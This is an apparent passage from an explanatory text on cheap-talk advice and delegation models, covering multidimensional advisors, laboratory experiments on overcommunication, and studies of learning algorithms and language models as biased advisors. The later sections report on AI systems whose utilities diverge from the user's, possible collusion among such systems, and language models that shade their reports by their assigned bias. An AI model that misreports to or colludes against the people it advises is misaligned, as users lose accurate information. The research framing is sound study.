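The head wants (7, 5), so his squared miss is 2² + 1² = 5 if he is honest. If he reports D = 4, she spends (6, 2), and if he reports D = −2, she spends (4, 6). His squared miss is 10 in both cases. With the treasurer's answer fixed, each extra million for equipment takes 2 million from staff. The head can therefore move the budgets only at right angles to his bias, and no such move brings them closer to what he wants. The treasurer faces the same problem with T. He wants (6, 3), and his squared miss is 2 if he is honest and 4 if he changes T by 3 in either direction.

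Multiplying both biases by ten would change nothing, because the questions depend only on the directions of the biases. The method works as long as the two biases don't lie along the same line. If budgets can take any value, every pair of answers corresponds to some possible pair of budgets, so the manager never has to interpret a contradiction.

Battaglini applies this result to a puzzle about legislatures. One-dimensional models imply that a legislature learns most from committees that share its views, yet many congressional committees seem to have strong leanings of their own. If policy has several dimensions, even a committee with extreme views can be informative. His opening example is the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act, in which supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health and the environment, while opponents talked about jobs. The two sides did specialise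 by subject, but his construction, taken literally, would have them swap subjects, because each is most credible on the matter it isn't trying to push.

### How far the objections reach

In Ambrus and Takahashi's example, a policymaker divides a fixed sum among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's method, the left-wing analyst reports how much the military should get, and the right-wing analyst reports how much education should get. If the total is 10 million and they report 7 million and 4 million, the reports exceed the total and can't both be true. The policymaker must then choose a budget that neither analyst would have lied to get.

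Full revelation is always possible with two advisors if the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the distance between the two most extreme states. It is impossible if the biases are large enough and point in sufficiently different directions.

Ambrus and Takahashi also consider a stricter requirement, that nearly consistent reports lead to nearly the same decision. In two dimensions, if the set of states has a smooth boundary and the biases point in different directions, this requirement rules out full revelation, however small the biases are. But under mild conditions, the advisors still convey some information, however large their biases are, unless the biases are exactly opposed. There is therefore still a good case for asking two advisors.

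The order of speaking matters too. Suppose the head answers first in the equipment and staff example, and the treasurer hears him. The head now reports D = 2 instead of 1. The treasurer's best reply is T = 14.5, and the manager spends 5.5 and 3.5. The head's squared miss falls from 5 to 4.5 and the treasurer's from 2 to 0.5, so both do better while the manager does worse. Miura describes a similar compromise over alcohol taxes, where two experts who disagree about the total tax may still agree on a wine tax that is too low and a whisky tax that is too high. Miura proves that when two advisors speak in turn about two unbounded dimensions, full revelation is possible only if their biases are opposed, and even then it requires a more restrictive rule for judging disagreements.

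The manager also has to know which way each advisor leans, though perhaps only roughly. According to *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019), whenever full revelation is possible, it is possible in a form robust to uncertainty about the biases.

Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin raised another objection in 2007, about a single advisor whose information on one matter also bears on another. Suppose the head has no bias about the staff budget but a large one about equipment. The right staff budget is either 0 or 1, and the manager expects the right equipment budget to be 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. If the right staff budget is 0 and the head says it is 1, he loses 1 on staff but gains 1.2z − 0.6 on equipment, where z is the equipment budget he wants. He therefore lies whenever z is above 1.33, even though he and the manager agree about staff. Ambrus and Takahashi report that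 Levy and Razin found a range of settings in which the most informative equilibrium approaches babbling as the bias grows.

This spillover doesn't affect the equilibrium with two advisors. In that equilibrium, the other advisor's answer leaves the manager with nothing to guess, so she has no reason to infer anything more from the head's answer.

### One advisor who compares issues

The previous section showed that an advisor who always wants more money can credibly compare two projects, even if he is known to favour one of them. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* gives a geometric argument for why this works.

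Their example is a news network that wants its audience to think two political scandals are serious. It gains four times as much from raising the audience's estimate of the first scandal as from raising its estimate of the second. Each scandal's seriousness is independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the possible states form a square. The network reports only which side of a line through the middle of the square the state is on. Turning the line through half a circle swaps the two sides, so the message that was better for the network becomes the worse one. At some angle in between, the network must gain equally from both messages, so it has no reason to lie.

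With the first scandal on the horizontal axis, the line here has a slope of about 0.36. If the network plays up the first scandal, the audience's estimates are about 0.56 for the first and 0.26 for the second. If it plays up the second, they are 0.44 and 0.74. The report reduces the variance of what the audience doesn't know by over a third.

The network can divide each side in the same way, then divide the resulting parts. With linear preferences over N issues, this can reveal almost everything in N − 1 dimensions, leaving out only the dimension along which the advisor wants to exaggerate.

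Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that if the advisor's wishes depend only slightly on the state, his gain from lying is close to zero. It need not be exactly zero, so their result is consistent with Levy and Razin's. Even a small gain may be reason enough for a very biased advisor to abandon an honest comparison.

### Competition among AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a person can get the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI system by consulting several misaligned ones. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a in state y, and let U₁ to U_k be the utilities of the k systems or of the companies behind them. Their condition, *approximate market alignment*, requires non-negative weights w₁ to w_k that sum to 1 and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

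| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

The number ε measures how far the best mix is from the user's own utility. No single system has to be close to that utility. For example, each drug company might sponsor a medical AI that favours its own products. If every relevant company takes part, the systems' biases offset each other, and the average matches the doctor's aims.

The head and the treasurer in the one-budget example meet the condition exactly. The average of (a − s − 0.1)² and (a − s + 0.1)² is (a − s)² + 0.01, which is the manager's loss plus a constant, so ε is zero. The head and the sales director don't meet it, because any mix of their utilities is biased upwards by at least 0.1.

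Unlike in cheap talk, each company in this model commits to a rule for how its system converses, as it does when it releases a system with fixed weights, and the user knows these rules. Competition matters when an advisor, unlike the head in the budget example, would commit to less than complete honesty.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a trial in which two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 when the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 when the judge convicts an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 when the judge acquits an innocent defendant, 1 when the judge acquits a guilty one and nothing for a conviction. The judge's payoff is always the sum of the two advisors' payoffs.

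If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which makes the report just credible enough for the judge to acquit everyone reported innocent. The judge gets 1.67 on average, no more than without any advice. But a prosecutor who takes the defence into account can raise his average from 0.67 to 1.33 by revealing everything. Whenever the judge does worse than under full disclosure, the two lawyers' combined payoff is also lower, so at least one of them would gain by disclosing everything.

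The three main theorems build on this argument. Each applies to every equilibrium among the systems.

1. If a perfectly aligned system could tell the user her best action, she gets at least the utility that system would give her, minus 2ε.
2. A weaker requirement is enough if the user honestly reports her beliefs in every round and chooses actions at random, with better ones more likely. What she and the systems know must also overlap in a certain sense. Her loss then includes 2ε, an error from imperfect communication and a cost of choosing at random.
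3. If she tests all the systems and then uses only the best one, she again gets within 2ε of what an aligned system would give her. This needs no further assumption about the information. Each company cares what she does even if she picks a rival.

The second theorem describes a limit more than a practical guarantee. With two actions, the paper's bounds require about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to bring the error in her estimates below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90 percent probability. The third theorem describes something a company could do when choosing a supplier, although it assumes that the test measures usefulness correctly.

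### How plausible is the condition?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of systems can match a person better than any single one. In one experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt describing an ordinary person, and these ratings stood in for the user's. The model then rated the scenarios again under 100 rewordings of the prompt. The best mix of these versions with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version. In a second experiment, where the target was real average film ratings, the reduction was about 75 percent. In a third, mixes of nine language models usually matched individual Americans' survey answers better than the best single model did.

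They also computed equilibria for small games in which a user picks one of up to six systems. Her utility never fell below the theoretical bound and usually exceeded it. In most cases, adding a second system significantly increased her utility.

The mixing experiments only partly support the condition. They measured average errors, whereas ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The results also suggest that the versions share some misalignment. If the 100 versions had erred independently around the target, a simple average would have removed nearly all the error, but it did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single version. The successful mixes used weights fitted to known answers. The theorems don't require a user to know the weights, but suitable weights must exist.

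These were versions of one model, so their errors were likely to be similar. Systems from different companies may differ more, but the experiments don't show how much more. The paper's probabilistic argument for market alignment assumes that each system's utility equals the user's on average and that the systems' errors are independent. The paper names six providers as examples, but even under those assumptions, with ten actions and ten states, its formula requires 415 systems to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95 percent probability.

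Fewer systems can be enough in a simple problem, but a shared bias makes that much less likely. Suppose six systems advise on one budget. If each is equally likely to lean up or down, independently of the others, the chance that they don't all lean the same way is 97 percent, and some mix of them then matches the manager exactly. Now suppose their biases are normally distributed around a shared upward bias of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that even one of them leans down is only 13 percent, and adding more systems trained in the same way would raise it slowly.

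The theorems are about whether any one system would gain by changing its behaviour alone, so they don't cover collusion, where systems change together. Two advisors with different aims can both gain while the manager loses, as the head and the treasurer do when they compromise over equipment and staff.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a user who draws correct conclusions from everything she hears and systems that reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute. They also expect commitment to become a less accurate assumption as AI systems remember more and adapt. A company could then no longer promise in advance how its system will converse, and cheap talk might describe the situation better.

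## Do people behave as the models predict?

In a real firm, nobody can measure a division head's bias or check what he privately knew. Economists therefore test these models in laboratories, where they set the bias themselves and record the true state. Most participants are students playing for modest sums.

### Advice in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, built a small version of Crawford and Sobel's model. Their three main sessions had 92 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 as the state. The advisor saw it and sent a message of the form "The number I received is …", and the principal then chose an action a from 1 to 9. She earned

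110 − 10·|s − a|^1.4

points. The advisor's formula had s + b in place of s. No two people met more than once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what people did. A correlation of 1 between messages and states means messages track the state perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Bias b | States the advisor should reveal | Messages and states: predicted, actual | Actions and states: predicted, actual | Principal's points: predicted, actual |
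|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | each one | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 | 110.0, 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 1–3 or 5–9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 1 or 3–9 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | none | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.21 | 71.6, 65.8 |

In Cai and Wang's experiment, advisors revealed less when their bias was larger, as the theory predicts. But at every bias above 0.5, their messages were more informative than in any equilibrium, which the researchers call *overcommunication*.

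The principals did not benefit from the extra information. At a bias of 4, they earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The advisors earned 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5. Principals lost points because they took messages too literally. When an advisor with this bias said "5", the average state was 3.25, and in 44 percent of cases the state was 1. Choosing 5 after that message earned about 70 points on average, whereas choosing 3 would have earned about 80.

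In equilibrium, an advisor can't systematically fool the principal, so her average action should be the same as if he had said nothing. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* checked this with Cai and Wang's data and found that advisors shifted the average action in every version of the experiment.

Overcommunication persisted when Cai and Wang changed the payoffs and when advisors saw only a noisy signal of the state, which suggests that principals weren't simply deferring to an expert. It also didn't clearly decline over 31 rounds. But practice may matter more in other settings. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two advisors with privately known biases reported at the same time. These advisors also revealed more than equilibrium predicts, but they exaggerated more and more as the experiment went on,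 and communication broke down.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, also found overcommunication, in an experiment that tracked the advisors' eye movements. Their 60 students at the California Institute of Technology played 45 rounds each, with states from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2. With a bias of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, yet the correlations among states, messages and actions were around 0.3 when partners changed from round to round. They were around 0.5 in Wang and colleagues' earlier sessions with fixed pairs. Fixed pairs let players build reputations, so the sessions with changing partners are the better test of the one-shot model.

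These results fit a general finding that cheap talk in experiments is far more informative than standard theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite a 2020 survey by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim in support of it.

### Three explanations

People may reveal too much because they dislike lying, because some listeners believe whatever they hear, or because they think only a step or two ahead. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern of behavior in the budget example.

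Suppose first that lying has a cost. If the head reports m in state s, he loses k(m − s)² in addition to his usual loss, where k measures how much he minds. To keep the algebra simple, let states and budgets have no upper or lower limit. If the manager subtracts a fixed amount c from every report, the head chooses m to minimise

(m − c − s − b)² + k(m − s)².

Her correction is right only if his best report is m = s + c, which requires c = b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, he exaggerates by 0.2, she subtracts 0.2, and she learns the state exactly. He incurs the penalty for lying without misleading her, because she would subtract 0.2 even if he told the truth.

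Kartik shows that when the scale has a top, heads in the highest states run out of room to exaggerate and crowd together on the highest messages, while those in low states still reveal their state. If lying costs explain the experiments, we should therefore see inflated claims, better information about low states than high ones, and principals who correct for the inflation on average. Kartik also finds that, in the uniform-quadratic example, advice can beat full delegation at any bias once lying is costly enough.

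Now suppose that lying is free, but a share γ of managers take every report at face value and the head can't tell who they are. Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani studied credulous listeners in 2007. In the simplified budget example, the head minimises

(1 − γ)(m − c − s − b)² + γ(m − s − b)²,

and the sceptical managers' correction is right when c = b/γ. If a quarter of managers are credulous and b = 0.1, he exaggerates by 0.4. Sceptical managers subtract 0.4 and get the budget exactly right, and credulous ones overspend by 0.4. Averaged over all managers, overspending is γ × b/γ = b, the same as under full delegation. Credulity therefore predicts a systematic shift in the advisor's favour, which lying costs alone do not.

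The third explanation is *level-k* reasoning. A level-0 advisor tells the truth, and a level-0 principal believes him. A level-1 advisor expects to be believed, so he adds his bias, b, to the truth, and a level-1 principal subtracts b. A level-2 advisor adds 2b, and so on. These adjustments could continue forever, which is why economists looked for an equilibrium, but real people stop after a step or two. Level-k reasoning therefore predicts that each advisor exaggerates by a characteristic multiple of b, and that principals go wrong whenever they subtract a different amount from the one he added.

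Individual behaviour fits the third explanation fairly well. Cai and Wang could assign about 75 percent of their participants to one of its types. When the bias was 1, advisors in *Pinocchio's Pupil* most often sent messages one or two above the truth. Wang and colleagues classified 18 percent of advisors as level 0, 25 percent as level 1 and 25 percent as level 2. Another 18 percent played the equilibrium strategy, and 14 percent chose the best response to how principals actually behaved.

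The eye movements help separate limited reasoning from guilt. Advisors looked at the payoffs for the true state about five times as long as at those for any other state, although a principal who doesn't know the state has to consider them all. They also looked at their own payoffs at least 40 percent longer than at the principal's. If guilt kept them honest, those who looked more at the principal's payoffs should have lied less. But with a bias of 2, they lied more, by an average of 0.88 compared with 0.71 for the others.

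Still, lying does seem to cause stress or take mental effort. Advisors' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, and pupils widen under both. So the experiment is evidence against guilt as the main cause of overcommunication, but it doesn't show that people lie easily.

The systematic shift in principals' actions is also evidence that lying costs aren't the whole explanation, since principals who understood those costs would correct for them. But we can't use the shift to distinguish credulity from limited reasoning, because the level-0 principal is credulous. Cai and Wang got a good fit with another model, *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people hold correct beliefs but make random mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often.

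How much people overcommunicate may also depend on the task. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the eye-tracking study's game with participants in Taiwan and found similar overcommunication, but behaviour was closer to equilibrium in a version with only three states. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* raises the possibility that the effect is partly an artefact of how people have to communicate in the laboratory. Messages in most of these games are single numbers, which makes it natural for an advisor to take the true number and add a bit.

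### Choosing between advice and delegation

Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim published an experiment on this choice in 2012, using two games that Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) describe in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*. In the first, the worker's favourite action is the manager's worst, but the two agree about the other three. She should ask for advice, because he can honestly say which of the three is best and she can avoid the fourth. In the second, the manager and worker agree in one state and disagree in the other, so he always reports the state where they agree. His advice is worthless, and she should delegate.

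Managers mostly chose as predicted, but a substantial share of those in the second game kept the decision. Lai and Lim explain this by level-k reasoning, in which a manager who expects workers to be less than fully strategic also expects some useful advice. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof point out that a manager in the first game who could forbid the fourth action would do as well by delegating, so the experiment may understate people's willingness to delegate within limits.

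In their own experiment, reported in full in June 2026, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof let managers set such limits. A worker knows which of four states holds, and someone must choose project A, B or C. Each cell gives the manager's payoff first, then the worker's.

| State | Probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/3 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | q/3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
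| 4 | 1 − q | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The manager and the worker agree in the first three states. In the fourth, the manager wants A, the worker wants C, and B is a compromise. The probability that they agree, q, measures alignment.

If a self-interested worker chooses from the permitted list, the manager's expected payoff is

- 10 + 250q/3 if she permits all three projects
- 80 − 50q/3 if she permits A and B
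- 120 − 280q/3 if she permits only A.

She should therefore delegate fully when q is above 7/10, permit A and B when q is between 12/23 (about 0.52) and 7/10, and permit only A when q is below 12/23, which amounts to not delegating.

Whether the manager should prefer advice to the best list depends on which equilibrium she and the worker reach. If neither randomises, advice never beats the best list. But for q between about 0.47 and 0.77, there is also an equilibrium in which a worker in state 4 sometimes claims state 2 and sometimes state 3. When the manager hears "3", she picks C with probability 7/11 and A otherwise, which makes that claim risky for him. At q = 0.6, this equilibrium gives her 75.3 on average, compared with 70 from the best list. The theory therefore predicts tighter limits as alignment falls, but no particular trend in how often managers delegate.

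The experiment ran in two waves at the University of Amsterdam with 466 participants, half of them as managers. The first wave, in 2014, used q = 0.75 and 0.6, and the second used 0.6 and 0.4. Everyone played 20 rounds with advice and 20 with delegation before the managers could choose between the two. The table shows the last ten rounds of compulsory delegation and the first ten of free choice.

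| | q = 0.75 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best list in theory | A, B, C | A, B | A |
| **Compulsory delegation:** three projects permitted | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Two permitted | 29% | 64% | 45% |
| One permitted | 5% | 23% | 42% |
| **Free choice:** manager keeps the decision | 63% | 65% | 71% |
| Delegates, three permitted | 29% | 3% | 1% |
| Delegates, two permitted | 7% | 27% | 16% |
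| Delegates, one permitted | 1% | 4% | 13% |

When managers had to delegate, they set tighter limits as alignment fell, permitting an average of 2.6 projects at the highest alignment, 1.9 at the middle level and 1.7 at the lowest. When delegation was optional, the share who delegated fell only from 37 to 29 percent. This trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), though a test of this size could have missed a modest trend.

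People seem more willing to delegate when they can set limits. In the last ten rounds of the second wave, managers could only delegate fully or keep the decision. The share who delegated was 15 percent at q = 0.6 and 6 percent at q = 0.4, well below the shares when they had been able to restrict the worker.

Workers mostly used their discretion as the theory assumes. With full freedom in state 4, they chose their own favourite in roughly 75 to 87 percent of cases and the compromise in most of the rest. Earlier research by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that people may punish a principal who restricts them. Here, a worker in state 3 who could choose only A or B could punish the principal by picking A, which left both with nothing, but workers did this in at most 10 percent of cases.

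### Honest when it costs nothing

When giving advice, workers almost always told the truth in the three states where interests agreed. Most messages in those states were accurate even at q = 0.4, where theory predicts no communication. In state 4, workers were open about the conflict in only 2 percent of cases at q = 0.75, 7 percent at 0.6 and 12 percent at 0.4.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few credulous managers can produce this pattern. Suppose sceptical managers choose A whatever they hear, so a worker in state 2 gets nothing from them. If a share γ of managers believe what they are told, he can earn 100γ on average by honestly reporting state 2. He loses nothing by telling the truth, so he does, and his message becomes informative to sceptical managers as well.

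The direct evidence that lying aversion or credulity drives the results is weak. In a separate game, workers saw a number from 1 to 6 and earned more the higher the number they reported. In that game, 34 percent of workers always told the truth, and 47 percent of managers believed every report. But workers who lied more in this game were hardly more likely to lie in state 4 (the correlation was 0.10 and not significant), and managers' credulity predicted their behaviour about as poorly. In the 2016 version of the paper, the two authors concluded that neither lying aversion nor credulity seemed to drive the results. The later version gives credulity a modest role, mainly because the overall pattern of results fits that explanation.

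As in Cai and Wang's experiment, informative messages didn't guarantee good decisions. At q = 0.4, whether managers took advice or delegated, they earned less on average than if they had ignored the worker and always chosen A. They earned significantly more with advice than with delegation only at q = 0.6.

### Holding on to control

People may also keep a decision because they like making it themselves. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening tested a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model, in which people must spend effort to become informed. Principals often kept authority when they would have earned more by giving it up. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz separated the value people place on deciding from the money they expect it to bring, and found that most people were willing to give up some money for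 the right to decide.

A taste for control should distort close decisions most, because in those even a small one is enough to reverse the theory's advice. In the earlier illustration of Aghion and Tirole's model, with a congruence of 0.8, delegation raised the principal's payoff from 0.391 to 0.398, so she would keep authority if having it were worth 2 percent of her payoff. In the budget example, with b = 0.1, delegation reduces her loss from 0.0308 to 0.0100. To refuse to delegate there, she would have to value control at a quarter of what she loses by deciding with no information.

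But not every manager who keeps a decision does so out of a taste for control. In the Amsterdam experiment, managers' answers to questions about control, power and authority didn't predict whether they delegated. Managers who had earned more under delegation than with advice were more likely to delegate (correlations between 0.34 and 0.60). Since advice worked about as well as delegation or better, keeping the decision was often reasonable.

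### Which predictions survive

The models are best at predicting the direction in which behavior changes. Advisors reveal less as their bias grows, and managers who delegate set tighter limits as alignment falls. These results don't prove that people reason their way to an equilibrium. If each advisor simply added a fixed amount to the truth, their reports would also convey less as that amount grew, because more of them would hit the top of the scale.

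People communicate more than the models predict. They still exchange information at biases where equilibrium allows none, and neither side behaves as the babbling equilibrium requires. The models are still a useful warning to principals, because a principal in Cai and Wang's experiment would have done better by ignoring the messages, as that equilibrium requires, and better still by discounting them correctly.

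These experiments largely leave untested Dessein's claim that delegation usually beats advice. The claim concerns an agent whose ideal action differs from the principal's by the same amount in every state. In Lai and Lim's first game, the principal and agent disagreed only about one particular action, whatever the state. In their second game and in Amsterdam, whether the two agreed depended on the state. The experiments do show that two of the things Dessein's model leaves out, unexpectedly honest advice and a liking for control, make people more likely to keep the decision.

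## Do AI systems behave as the models predict?

Researchers have tested both simple learning algorithms and language models in the advice game. The algorithms have no information about the game except the payoffs they receive, whereas the language models read a description of the game and write a message.

### Two algorithms that learn together

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) have one algorithm play the advisor and another the principal. The state is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with equal probability. The advisor has six messages, with no meaning at the start, and the principal chooses among eleven actions from 0 to 1.

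The advisor's algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, m), for every combination of state and message. This number estimates the payoff from sending message m in state s. After each round, the algorithm moves the entry it has just used a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received:

new Q(s, m) = old Q(s, m) + 0.1 × [payoff − old Q(s, m)].

The principal's algorithm does the same with a table of messages and actions. Each algorithm picks an option with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the option's estimated payoff and τ, the "temperature", controls how much the algorithm experiments. The temperature starts at 0.1, so a message whose estimated payoff is 0.02 below that of the best message is sent 82 percent as often. After 600,000 rounds, the temperature has fallen to about 0.005, and the same message is sent only 2 percent as often as the best one. Neither algorithm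 keeps a record of earlier rounds beyond its table, so the principal can't punish a past lie.

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. Most simulations ended at or very close to an equilibrium, typically within a million rounds. The exceptions were mainly near the biases at which full honesty stops being an equilibrium or babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Even there, neither side could have gained more than about 0.00085 on average by changing its behaviour alone.

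The advice became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. Because the states are 0.2 apart, full honesty is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, and above 0.3 babbling is the only equilibrium. Between these values, the algorithms reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They tended to reach the less informative one when the advisor was nearly indifferent between the two. When the bias was below 0.1, they often did worse than they could have, and they settled on full honesty only when the bias was almost zero.

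The results were similar with three or nine states and with other loss functions, and longer experimentation brought the algorithms closer to the best equilibrium. So two programs that don't use Bayes' rule can find the equilibria of the advice game by trial and error. But they don't reproduce the overcommunication seen in people, and the results only partly support the common assumption that players will find the finest partition.

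### A principal who always knows the code

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, also use a learning advisor, but their principal doesn't need to learn because she knows in every round how the algorithm currently chooses its messages. She picks the average state given the message she hears. The algorithm keeps experimenting throughout, always sending a small share of its messages at random.

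Random messages can lead heads to exaggerate even when they want the same thing as the manager. Suppose that early in training a fifth of all messages are random and the rest are honest. When the manager hears "0.1", she allows for the chance that the message is random and spends 0.18. When she hears "0", she spends 0.10. An unbiased head in state 0.1 therefore gets the right budget by saying "0". Heads in high states have the same reason to overstate, so messages bunch at both ends of the scale.

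The loss was small in simulations with 21 states and no bias, where the algorithm's advice was worth between 98.0 and 99.7 percent of full information even when the algorithm started by babbling. The advice was never worth the full 100 percent, even when the algorithm started out fully honest.

Calvano and colleagues prove that no outcome is stable once the advisor's bias exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states), so the algorithm never converges. The instability comes from how the principal interprets a message that the advisor no longer sends.

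In the two-interval equilibrium for b = 0.1, the manager spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the algorithm sends a third message, "middle", only when it experiments, the manager learns nothing from it, because the algorithm experiments equally often in every state. She therefore spends 0.5, which is exactly what a head in state 0.4 wants. The algorithm then learns to send "middle" on purpose in every state between 0.225 and 0.475. Using all its messages as synonyms doesn't avoid the problem either, because small differences in how often it sends each one then grow.

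A simplified calculation of what happens next repeats two steps. The algorithm switches to the best message for each state given the manager's last budgets, and the manager then adjusts her budgets to the new code.

| Step | "Low" sent in states below | "Middle" sent up to | Budgets after "low", "middle", "high" | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.475 | 0.11, 0.35, 0.74 | 0.0143 |
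| 2 | 0.131 | 0.444 | 0.07, 0.29, 0.72 | 0.0171 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.405 | 0.04, 0.24, 0.70 | 0.0206 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.371 | 0.02, 0.21, 0.69 | 0.0237 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.346 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.67 | 0.0264 |
| 6 | never | 0.326 | none, 0.16, 0.66 | 0.0284 |

Heads in low states keep moving up to "middle" to get more money, until nobody sends "low". The manager then treats "low" as uninformative and spends 0.5 when she hears it, so heads in middling states start sending it and the cycle starts again. At every step her loss is below 0.0308, the least she can lose in any equilibrium. She benefits because the algorithm keeps using codes that couldn't last, and she always knows the current one. The head's average loss is hers plus 0.01, as before, so he benefits too.

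The full simulations, with 21 messages and gradual learning, follow the same pattern, which Calvano and colleagues call an "escalator". The algorithm lumps many high states together. Below a cutoff, it reveals the state almost exactly, in a code that keeps changing. Both sides do better on average than in the best equilibrium, although Calvano and colleagues show this only by simulation.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform such as Airbnb, which suggests prices to its hosts, could gain by leaving its advice to a learning algorithm. The gain depends on hosts keeping up as the meaning of the algorithm's messages changes. Calvano and colleagues suspect that if hosts adapt more slowly than the algorithm, the advice will be less informative and may become babbling, meaning messages that carry no information.

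The designer also has to decide how quickly the algorithm should stop experimenting. If interests are aligned, lowering the temperature, which controls how much the algorithm experiments, very slowly to a very low level nearly always leads to full honesty. But if interests aren't aligned, slower reductions eventually make the advisor worse off, so a designer who doesn't know whether there is a bias may prefer to end experimentation sooner.

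### Why one pair settles and the other doesn't

The most likely explanation for the difference is how each principal responds to unused messages. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the principal has only a table of past payoffs. Once the advisor stops sending a message, the principal's entries for it stop changing. Condorelli and Furlan report that when they added superfluous messages, the principal's responses gave the advisor no reason to use them. Experimentation also fades to zero, so the advisor eventually stops testing unused messages.

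In Calvano and colleagues' model, the principal works out afresh what an unused message means, and her interpretation always gives some advisor a reason to send it. The results depend little on her being perfectly rational, because Calvano and colleagues show that they extend to a principal who learns, as long as she learns much faster than the advisor. But Condorelli and Furlan's two algorithms learn at the same rate.

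### Language models that add their bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tested eight language models as the advisor in the uniform-quadratic game. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B.

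Each prompt gave the state to six decimal places, the bias and the advisor's payoff rule, and asked for one short message. One version was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed accuracy and honesty. The researchers collected 39,569 responses, including some from follow-up tests.

They measured how much the messages revealed by dividing the scale into 20 equal bins and calculating the share of uncertainty about the state's bin that a message removes. The score runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full honesty. A message that reveals only which half of the scale contains the state scores 0.23, because it answers one of the roughly 4.3 yes-or-no questions needed to find the right bin.

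| Bias b | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full honesty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages. As with people, the messages conveyed less information as the bias grew, but still far more than is possible in equilibrium. Whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty made almost no difference.

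The models mostly reported the true state plus their bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The level-1 advisor of the previous section reports the same way because he expects to be believed. A manager who knows the rule can subtract b and learn the state. Even a manager who takes every report at face value loses only b², the same as under full delegation. At b = 0.12 that loss is 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 in the best equilibrium.

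The models didn't follow this rule perfectly. If every message had been exactly the state plus the bias, the score would have been 1 at every bias, so some messages at larger biases must have been less precise.

### Can the models find the equilibrium?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

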